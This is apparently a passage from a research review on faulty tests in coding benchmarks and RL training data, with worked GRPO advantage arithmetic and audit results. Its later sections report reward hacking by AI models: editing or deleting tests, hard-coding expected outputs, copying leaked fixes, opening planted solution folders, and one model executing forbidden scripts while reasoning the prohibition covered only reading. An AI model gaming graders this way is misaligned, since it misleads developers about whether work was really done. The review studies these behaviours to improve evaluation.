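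OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, and over-strict tests are one reason models fail, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, but that would be the overall rate only if the 362 unaudited tasks had no such flaws.

Aggarwal and Hu examined all 500 tasks by giving two language models each task's statement and tests. They flagged a task if both models classified its tests as rejecting some reasonable correct fix, which happened for 23% of the tasks. On a separate set of tasks with known labels, the method caught 89% of those with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so the method's accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

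OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had memorized some of the solutions, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted less than five months. In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks.

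In one review, AI agents investigated each task in its environment, where they could run the tests and check whether conventions in the surrounding code settled an apparent ambiguity. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and decided whether the task was broken. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other review, five experienced engineers judged each task from its statement, tests and reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%.

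OpenAI sorted the problems into four categories:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't give.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

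The reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%. Low-coverage tests let wrong programs pass, so the 30% is neither a false-negative rate nor the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts miss any broken tasks among them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

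### What SWE-Bench Pro V2 changed

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026), Dan, Da and colleagues released a revised public set with 642 of the 731 tasks. They discarded the other 89, repaired 391 of those they kept, and changed the remaining 251 only by improving the shared grading software.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
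| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The first two rows most closely match the over-strict tests in the other audits, and they cover 156 tasks, or 21% of the original set. Many of the grading faults could also fail correct programs. For example, the old software couldn't install the hidden tests if the model had edited a data file that the tests also changed. Two models lost a total of 44 runs this way.

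The team's rule was to correct the instructions and leave the tests unchanged. One task asks for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, models followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". The team rewrote the instructions to require removing ".app". If a test depended on how the reference patch was written, the team discarded the task, because explaining the requirement would have revealed the solution. To check each rewrite, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

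Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the revised set, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. Results on 27 tasks with rewritten instructions suggest that flaws in the tasks caused many of the earlier failures. Every system tested on the old versions failed the same 18 of the 27, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. But the new instructions also give the models more help, and the models may have memorized some of the public fixes.

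### Looser tests also admit wrong programs

Another way to repair a task is to loosen its tests. A test for pylint-4551 could ignore `get_annotation` and check only the finished diagram. But removing a check may also let wrong programs pass. To measure both effects, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the tasks they had flagged, then re-graded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix. Of these, 1,331 (61%) passed the looser tests.

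For comparison, they made the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few patches from each, and in four of the five tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered. Some of the 61% are probably wrong as well. The loosened test for pylint-4661 accepts any absolute path that names pylint, apart from the old location and places directly in the home directory. It would accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

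If all the newly accepted patches were correct, the 30 leading agents would each gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered the scores of a similar group of agents, so wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted patches partly cancel out in an agent's total score, though not in the reward for a single program.

Loosening a test suite can reduce or increase errors, depending on how often the model writes correct programs. Suppose a strict suite accepts 60% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, and a looser version accepts 95% and 10%. If 500 of 1,000 programs are correct, the strict suite makes 225 errors (200 correct programs rejected and 25 wrong ones accepted) and the loose one makes 75. If 40 are correct, the strict suite makes 64 errors and the loose one makes 98, nearly all of them wrong programs that pass.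 At these rates, the strict suite makes fewer errors when fewer than one in eight programs are correct.

A tester can lower both error rates by writing tests from the behaviour that the task describes instead of from an existing fix. Datacurve did this by hand for its DeepSWE benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's tests check observable behaviour and not a specific implementation. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve had compared its tests with SWE-Bench Pro's on 30 tasks from each. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. The exact rates are uncertain because Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival and a language model decided which patches were correct. DeepSWE also has only 113 tasks, far fewer than developers use for training.

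## What grading errors do to training

### One wrong result in a group of eight

If the tests are right about every program in the group of eight in which two pass, each correct program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the tests also accept one of the wrong programs, three programs pass, the mean reward rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation rises to 0.484. Each passing program then gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each failing one gets about −0.77. The update now reinforces the wrong program that passed as strongly as it does each correct one.

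If the tests instead reject one of the two correct programs, only one program passes. It gets +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38. The rejected program is correct, but the update makes it less likely, along with the six wrong ones.

| What the tests do | Correct programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Make no error | +1.73 and +1.73 | −0.58 (all six) |
| Accept one wrong program | +1.29 and +1.29 | +1.29 (one), −0.77 (five) |
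| Reject one correct program | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 (all six) |

A grading error has its largest effect when the programs in a group are all correct or all wrong, and the group should therefore teach the model nothing. If all eight programs are wrong and the tests accept one, that program gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, and if all eight are correct and the tests reject one, it gets −2.65. An error can also keep the model from learning when it solves a hard task for the first time, because if the tests reject the one correct program, all the rewards are 0.

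### When errors are random

Over thousands of updates, these effects partly cancel. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what remains if the errors are random, meaning that every correct program has the same chance of passing and every wrong program has the same, usually lower, chance. Write TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. (It equals one minus the true-negative rate.) If a share *c* of the model's programs is correct, the mean reward is

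$$m = c\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-c)\,\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{FPR} + c\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

A correct program earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. GRPO subtracts the mean from both:

$$\text{correct: } \mathrm{TPR}-m=(1-c)(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}) \qquad \text{wrong: } \mathrm{FPR}-m=-c\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

With perfect tests, TPR − FPR is 1, and the two results are 1 − *c* and −*c*. Random errors multiply both by the same number, *J* = TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's index. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, explains that the group baseline removes the false-positive rate and *J* scales the signal. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so a correct program's average advantage exceeds a wrong program's by *J*/σ.

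The sign of *J* determines the direction of learning. If *J* is positive, correct programs pass more often than wrong ones, and their share grows. In the mathematical model, it approaches 100% unless it starts at zero. Grading errors only slow this growth, and training at *J* = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with error-free grading. If *J* is zero, correct and wrong programs pass equally often, and the share drifts in no particular direction. If *J* is negative, wrong programs pass more often, and further training makes the AI worse.

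Rad and colleagues checked this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and flipping test results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. Each score below is an average of five runs.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
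| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results change direction at *J* = 0, as the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence that errors affect only the speed of learning, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the model with *J* = 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind the one trained with perfect grading. It is not known whether it would have caught up.

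The two rows with *J* = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for the last stage of learning, but those formulas give faster progress when there are no false negatives, which would make false negatives the more harmful error. The size of σ is a better explanation. On a task where 13% of the programs are correct, σ is about 0.19 if the tests reject 70% of correct programs and 0.44 if they accept 70% of wrong ones, so *J*/σ is more than twice as large with the false negatives. In groups of eight, the difference shrinks to about 25%, because with false negatives many groups contain no passing program. On tasks that the model nearly always solves, the order reverses.

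### A good test suite can still reward mostly wrong programs

Even with a high *J*, many rewards on a hard task go to wrong programs, because wrong programs far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are correct, and the tests accept 10% of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the correct ones. *J* is 0.85, but 95 correct and 90 wrong programs pass, so about 49% of the passing programs are wrong.

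The model can still learn from such a task because the penalties for the 810 wrong programs that fail outweigh the rewards for the 90 that pass. But this works only if the 90 are a random selection of the wrong programs. If they passed because they share a mistake that no test checks for, any program with that mistake will keep passing and get the same reward as a correct one, so the reward won't train the model to avoid that mistake.

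Studies of random grading errors do not cover the persistent blind spots of an incomplete test suite. The experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped programs' test results at random, with new flips each time a problem came up again. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that training tolerates up to 15% of this noise with little loss. However, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* cautions that its controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

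### Errors that the model can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied grading errors that depend on what an answer looks like. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 instead of code because a computer can always work out the right result. This let them train a model with a deliberately faulty grader and still track its true accuracy. The table gives the percentage of new sums that two models solved after training.

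| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
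| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the grader rejected a common format, the models stopped using it and then learned the sums as usual. In an extreme version, the grader rejected every correct answer in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both then improved. If the grader rejects every answer to a question, however, the model cannot avoid the error this way and learns nothing from that question.

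Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers within 10% of the correct one, almost every answer passed by about step 50. In nearly every group, all four answers then received the same reward, so learning stalled. Rewarding the word "python" was far worse. The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output instead of doing the arithmetic. Rewarding "Certainly" left the arithmetic largely intact, because the word usually came before an ordinary worked solution.

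The effect of grading errors depended on whether the habit they rewarded went along with right or wrong answers, and on how common that habit was at the start. The initial error rate predicted the effect poorly. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the final results were worse, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low. In another, a model that had already had instruction training never wrote "python", so a faulty rule that rewarded the word had no effect.

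These effects were measured on arithmetic with deliberately planted grading errors, so their sizes do not carry over to code, though the mechanism might. The 25 Django patches that did not convert the password to text would pass the original test, and so would any later attempt with the same omission. Rewarding them would not make a model worse at the rest of the task, but the model would never learn the conversion from that test, which looks more like the plateau than the collapse.

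The effects found with real test suites have been milder so far. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an audit in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined in two public collections accepted at least one wrong solution. Its own experiment, with a plan fixed in advance, trained two models on coding tasks whose tests had naturally occurring gaps of this kind. The average effect on unseen problems stayed within a bound, both models improved, and the amount of reward given to wrong programs stayed flat during training. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, false positives soon became dominant.

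### The SWE-Gym audit

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, the public collection of repository tasks, and then trained models with and without the faulty tasks. They counted an error only if they could reproduce it by running code.

To find false negatives, two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests and flagged those that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged assertion, a coding agent wrote a "witness", a patch that follows the issue but differs from the reference patch in the detail the assertion checks, and ran the tests on it. The task counted as flawed if the tests rejected the witness and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. When the two models disagreed or were unsure, each examined the other's witness and they debated the case. These debates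 covered 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them.

Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected some correct fix. One of these tasks comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The issue says that removing a nonexistent permission should raise an error, and names the error. The test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which the issue never gives. Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Zhang and colleagues later trained, solved this task in none of eight attempts. After they added one sentence stating the message, the model solved it in seven.

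Running a witness proves that the tests reject it, but deciding whether it is a fair solution takes judgment. In 128 of the 1,091 cases, only one model upheld the verdict. For example, an issue in the medical-imaging library MONAI reports a problem with arrays, but the test also tries a plain integer. One model thought the integer went beyond the issue, while the other thought the cause described in the issue covered it. Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the verdicts. They agreed that the issue and the code left the tested detail open for 33 of 45 flagged assertions and for very few of the 30 unflagged ones. The 55% may therefore be somewhat high, but the models' verdicts clearly reflect a real difference between flagged and unflagged assertions.

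To measure false positives, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches by Qwen3.5-9B that had passed the tests. They counted a patch as wrong if both models judged it incorrect and a script confirmed it. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the reference patch but a different output on the patch being examined, showing that the patch broke something that used to work. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. The true share could well be higher, because another 37.3% remained undecided and the rule cannot catch a patch that breaks nothing but only partly fixes the bug.

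Zhang and colleagues repaired flawed tasks where they could, by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and removed the rest. The resulting set, SWE-Gym-Verified, has 1,087 tasks, 184 of them repaired.

### Unsolved tasks are often mislabelled

False negatives were much more common on tasks that the model never solved. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those that Qwen3.5-9B had failed in all eight attempts had an unfixed flaw of this kind, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. These figures rest on the two models' judgment, but the contrast was similar, at 61% and 21%, when Wang, Xu and He labelled the larger pool from which the sample came by hand. False positives were common at every level of difficulty, making up 19% to 36% of passing patches.

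Dropping every task the model never solves is not enough, because those tasks hardly affect training. A group in which every program fails has no influence on the weights. Flawed tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of all groups in training but only 0.9% of the mixed groups, in which some programs pass and others fail. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the mixed groups, and a filter based on pass rates keeps all of them.

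One group from such a task matches the example at the start of this section. The issue asks the developers of pandas to phase out a certain kind of input to `read_json`. All eight patches added a warning, as they should. The hidden test requires the wording of the developers' own warning, and only two patches reproduced it. Four of the others failed nothing except this test. By the formula above, the two would get +1.73 and the four −0.58, so the update taught the model to match a sentence. (The actual training used a variant of GRPO with a different scale, but the signs are the same.)

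In another moto task, the test covers a second function that isn't mentioned in the issue. Of 40 patches in training, 30 made the change described in the issue and failed only the test of the second function. The only patch that earned a reward also changed that function. Four of the five groups therefore contained only failures and gave the model nothing to learn from, and the fifth rewarded it for doing more than the issue required.

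### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks. The first was the sample of original tasks. The second was the same sample, but with the 77 tasks the model never solved replaced by tasks it sometimes solved. The third came from SWE-Gym-Verified and had the same spread of difficulty as the first. The fourth had the same tasks as the third, plus new tests built from the counterexamples. They trained the model on each set three times, using different random seeds, for 80 steps per run. The percentages are averages over the three runs, for single attempts at tasks from repositories not used in training.

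| Training set | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited tasks with added tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Single runs varied by a point or two, so the two groups' scores overlapped on each benchmark, but the average improvement across both benchmarks was larger in all three audited runs than in any original run. The difference appeared late in training. On 100 separate development tasks, models trained on the original data peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while those trained on the audited data ended at 53.0%.

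Simply replacing the never-solved tasks did not help overall. The resulting set had a larger share of mixed groups, 70.8%, than either the original or the audited set, but training on it improved on the untrained model by an average of only 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the original tasks and 3.9 for the audited ones. Excluding one poor run raises the gain to 2.3 points, still well below 3.9.

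The audited set differs from the original in two ways that could explain its advantage. It has fewer tasks that reward the wrong details, and its hard tasks are ones the model can learn to solve. The experiment cannot separate these effects. It is also a weak test of repairing issues, since only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue. Most of the change came from replacing flawed tasks with sound ones. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, which comes to at least $2,600 for 2,000 tasks and more than $1 million for the 800,000 in some collections.

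The 493 added tests, which covered 143 of the 512 tasks, had no detectable effect on the final scores, although they caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing. The reward during training fell by about 13 points on those 143 tasks, but stricter tests would lower the reward even if the model had not changed. To check this, Zhang and colleagues took patches from two runs without the added tests and regraded them with those tests. The reward fell by a similar amount, 13.2 points in one run and 14.5 in the other. Training with the added tests had made the model pass them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than in those two runs.

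In the runs without the new tests, the share of passing patches that those tests rejected also stayed at about 19% throughout. As in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the model did not learn to exploit gaps in the original tests, at least within 80 steps.

### The Arctic-SWE experiments

A month earlier, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Arctic-SWE* that stronger tests brought a clear gain. They began with 21,099 tasks from three public collections and ran the tests to confirm that 17,861 worked as described. An agent based on another model, Qwen3.8-27B, then tried to show that each test suite was wrong. It wrote both plausible but faulty patches and correct patches that differed from the reference, then ran them through the program that computes the training reward.

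In 30.0% of the tasks, a faulty patch earned the full reward. One task, from the image library Pillow, concerns inverting black-and-white images. Its only decisive test calls the function without checking the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. In another 17.6% of the tasks, the tests were too strict. After further checks, the agent kept 7,500 tasks and rewrote the issue in 1,233 of them to state what the tests require. No second model reviewed the rewritten issues, so some may reveal part of a solution.

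In the first controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on these 7,500 tasks and, in a separate run, on 7,500 that had passed the basic check but mostly failed the agent's review. Both sets had the same mix of sources. The model trained on the selected tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five comparison points. This supports the result of the SWE-Gym audit, but the baseline there was an ordinary sample of original tasks, while the baseline here was almost entirely rejects. (The exception was one of the three sources, which had too few rejects, so 31.5% of its control tasks had passed the review.) A developer who starts from unfiltered data, which also includes good tasks, should expect a smaller gain.

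In the second comparison, Liu and colleagues took the tasks whose tests were too loose and had an agent strengthen those tests. The agent could add only checks that followed from the issue or from the software's established behaviour. For doccmd, a tool that runs commands on code in documentation, it added a test with a user-chosen file extension, because a patch that recognized only the default extensions had been passing. The agent produced stronger tests for 91.7% of the tasks.

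They then trained one model with the original tests and another with the stronger tests, on the same 4,889 tasks. The model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified at step 200, while the other never got above 55.5% through step 350. As in the SWE-Gym experiment, the stronger tests made the training tasks look harder, but here the model trained with them did better on unseen tasks.

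Liu and colleagues did only one training run with each set of tests. Elsewhere they treat differences under about 2 points as normal variation between runs. The 3.6-point gap is larger than that, and the model trained with the stronger tests was ahead at every step compared, but a second pair of runs would have made the result much more certain. They also verified the new tests mainly on the reference patch and the unfixed code. They later checked that the tests reject a specific shortcut that had passed before, but only for 20 tasks.

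### Why the results on stronger tests differ

The two studies changed the reward by very different amounts. In the Arctic-SWE comparison, every task had tests that a faulty patch was known to pass, and every task got stronger tests. In the SWE-Gym experiment, 72% of the tasks kept their old tests. In a sample of passing patches from the SWE-Gym runs, 29% were wrong and the new tests caught a quarter of these, so only about 7% of all passing patches would have correctly lost their reward. The effect of such a small change could easily be too small to measure.

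The two groups also added different kinds of test. Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if it already passed on the original code, so their tests detect patches that break something else, but a patch that fixes only half of the reported bug can still pass. Liu and colleagues looked for such partial fixes and for shortcuts. In two of their three sources, 84% of the added tests fail on the unfixed code, and in the third 51% do, so most of them check the fix itself. Teaching a model to fix a bug completely could plausibly raise its score on new bugs more than teaching it to avoid side effects, but neither study tested this directly.

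The SWE-Gym experiment had three runs per set, and they varied enough that it could have missed a gain of about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, though probably not one of 3.6. Its SWE-Bench Pro V2 results are very weak evidence, because the whole average gain of 1.1 points comes from one run that reached 61.6%. The null result is therefore compatible with a modest real benefit. The Arctic-SWE estimate comes from single runs and could be too high by a similar amount.

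Training length probably explains less of the difference. The SWE-Gym runs were shorter, at 80 steps versus 200 or more, and false positives might take time to harm training. But the Arctic-SWE model trained with stronger tests scored higher at every step compared, so its advantage did not appear only late in training. The studies also used different models, tasks and training methods, any of which could have contributed.

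Both groups measured the outcome with benchmarks that have the same weakness as the training tasks. About 10% to 20% of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified are wrong, and a model that learned to avoid such patches would not score higher for it. This weakness affects both studies, so it cannot explain their disagreement, but it may have hidden part of the benefit in each. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot show whether the model wrote fewer wrong patches that pass. To find out, they would also have to grade the trained models' patches on the unseen tasks with stronger tests.

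## Exploiting the tests instead of solving the task

A wrong program can earn a reward even when the model didn't try to game the tests. The 25 Django patches that left the password unconverted look like ordinary attempts with a mistake that the test missed. In reward hacking, the model instead takes a shortcut, such as writing code that works only for the test inputs. The grader returns a 1 in both cases, so somebody has to read the code or the record of the model's commands to tell them apart. Some cases remain borderline even then, because nobody can observe intent directly.

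Most hacks in coding tasks are of three kinds:

- *Hard-coding expected outputs.* The program recognizes a test's input and returns the answer that the test expects, without computing it.
- *Interfering with the grader.* The model edits or deletes tests, changes how the grader compares results, or makes the test run stop early and report success.
- *Retrieving the answer.* The model finds the developer's fix and copies it. Repository tasks use old versions of public projects, so the fix is already on the internet. It may also be in the model's copy of the repository, if whoever built the task did not remove the later history.

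A retrieved fix is usually a correct program, so even perfect tests would accept it. Tests can catch hard-coding if they include inputs the model hasn't seen, but a developer has to control what the model can access to prevent retrieval.

### Why training reinforces a shortcut

If seven of eight attempts at a hard task fail without cheating and the eighth passes by copying the fix, GRPO gives the eighth attempt the strongest reinforcement possible in a group of that size. The update also reinforces the commands the model used to find the fix.

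The model has to try a shortcut before training can reinforce it, but in a large run even rare behaviour appears quickly. If the model takes a shortcut once in 1,000 attempts and every task allows it, a step of 512 attempts (the size DeepSeek used) has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and ten steps have about a 99% chance. A shortcut also carries over to other tasks more easily than a solution does. The fix for one Django bug helps little with the next, but searching the repository's history works wherever the later commits are still there. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained in four deliberately flawed games often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

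Impossible tasks are especially risky. If the tests contradict the task statement, or the task depends on a service that is offline, no honest attempt can pass. The model learns nothing from the task until a hack succeeds, and after that it learns only from hacks. An over-strict test can have nearly the same effect. All eight attempts failed on the moto task whose test required an unstated error message, but an attempt that looked up the developers' code would probably have passed.

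Flawed tests don't always lead to hacking. In the SWE-Gym runs described above, the share of passing patches that the added tests rejected stayed flat. But the gaps in the original tests varied from task to task, so perhaps no single habit would have exploited them all.

### How many tasks have a shortcut

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) were told to pass the grader without solving the task, and could not see the grader's code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A model judge separated the hacks from genuine solutions, and a manual check of 49 of the affected tasks found no mistakes.

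The audit shows what is possible when a model is told to hack. A model in ordinary training gets no such instruction, but it makes far more attempts, so it may find shortcuts that the audit missed. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), which describes a dataset of hackable tasks, links the problem to a growing market for tasks. Organizations reportedly spend large sums on them, and suppliers under pressure to deliver often don't check whether an agent could cheat the grader.

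### Tasks that only a hack can pass

To find out how often models hack without being told to, researchers need tasks on which a hack is easy to recognize. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a language model to alter the tests of existing tasks so that they contradicted the task statement. In one task, the function must count the integers in a range that are divisible by *k* and have equal numbers of even and odd digits. Between 10 and 20, with *k* = 3, there are two (12 and 18), but the altered test requires the answer three. A program that follows the statement fails this test, so a pass means that the model violated the statement. In a second version of each task, the tests contradict one another, for example by requiring two different results from the same call.

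Zhong and colleagues altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 competition problems. The models could read and edit the tests, but had instructions not to change them, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the competition problems with one altered result.

The methods differed by developer. On the contradictory repository tasks, OpenAI's models mixed four approaches: editing the tests, hard-coding, redefining what counts as equal, and tracking earlier calls so that the same call could return different results. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their hacks.

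Small changes to the setup had large effects. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated hacking, but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped models from editing the tests, but didn't stop them from hacking in other ways. On the contradictory competition problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's hacking rate from 92% to 1%, while o3's rate was still 33%. On the contradictory repository tasks, giving models the option to end the attempt and call for a human lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

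Those models date from 2025. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (August 2026), Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on ImpossibleBench. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks there, but at most 2% on EvilGenie, another benchmark for reward hacking. A model's hacking rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The tests that set training rewards are also normally hidden, and hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench prevented nearly all hacking.

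### Planted answers

Roth and colleagues built their own benchmark from 89 solvable command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. They added a folder to each task with the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left it there by accident. Software records any access to these files, so nobody has to judge the model's behaviour afterwards. Five models attempted every task under five different instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the model opened the planted files.

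| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any "hacking vulnerability" | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Don't exploit any information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

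Roth and colleagues consider the second row the most realistic, because a developer can forbid hacking in general but can't name a flaw that nobody has found yet. That general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but did not help with Gemini. Even under a precise prohibition, GLM-5.2 in one run executed the scripts in the folder and then reasoned that the instruction ruled out only reading them.

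The first row probably overstates the problem, because a notice in the folder explains what the files are but doesn't forbid opening them. In one run without an added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. But the software misses any hack that doesn't involve the folder, so total hacking could be higher.

The models opened the files more often on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more hacking on easier ones. This may be because opening a folder is equally easy on any task, while a model has to understand a large code base before it can satisfy a false test there.

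### Searching for a fix that isn't there

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answer altogether and counted how often models tried to find it. The November study used 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The sandbox had no internet access, the repository contained no later versions of the code, and the model could only read files and propose a fix. Eight models from Chinese developers and, for comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task three times.

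Nearly all of the eight models searched for the answer at some point, and at least one did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. A model typically first tried to solve the task. When it got stuck, it looked through the repository's history, then through deleted versions that the version-control system might still hold, then the rest of the disk. On a Linux networking task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository as it was before the fix, and that the fix might still be stored somewhere. It searched the disk, tried the internet, found nothing and went back to the problem.

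Gui recorded no hacking by Claude Opus 4.8. Similarly, Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Gui's counts probably include some ordinary engineering. The most severe category covers listing the directories of installed libraries, which a developer might do to see what is available. Gui allows for this on only one task, a build failure. The study also left out OpenAI's models, which were incompatible with its software. Gui believes the models learned to search in training environments that leaked answers. This explanation fits the way GRPO assigns rewards, but the study doesn't test it because Gui trained no models.

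### What leaked fixes do to a score

Liu and colleagues tested an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with 60 attempts where the later history and the internet were available and 60 in an isolated sandbox with neither. With both available, it solved the task in 39 attempts (65%) and hacked in 19. It found the fix in the history 17 times, fetched source code over the network seven times and read the developers' tests 13 times, sometimes doing more than one in the same attempt. In the sandbox, it solved the task in 30 attempts (50%) and did not hack in any.

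With so few attempts, the 15-point gap could be partly due to chance, but chance can't explain the difference between 19 hacks and none. The gap is also smaller than the share of attempts that involved hacks (19 of 60), probably because the agent could have solved some of those tasks on its own. In training, a copied fix that passed the tests would have earned the full reward whether or not the agent needed to copy it.

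### Effects beyond coding

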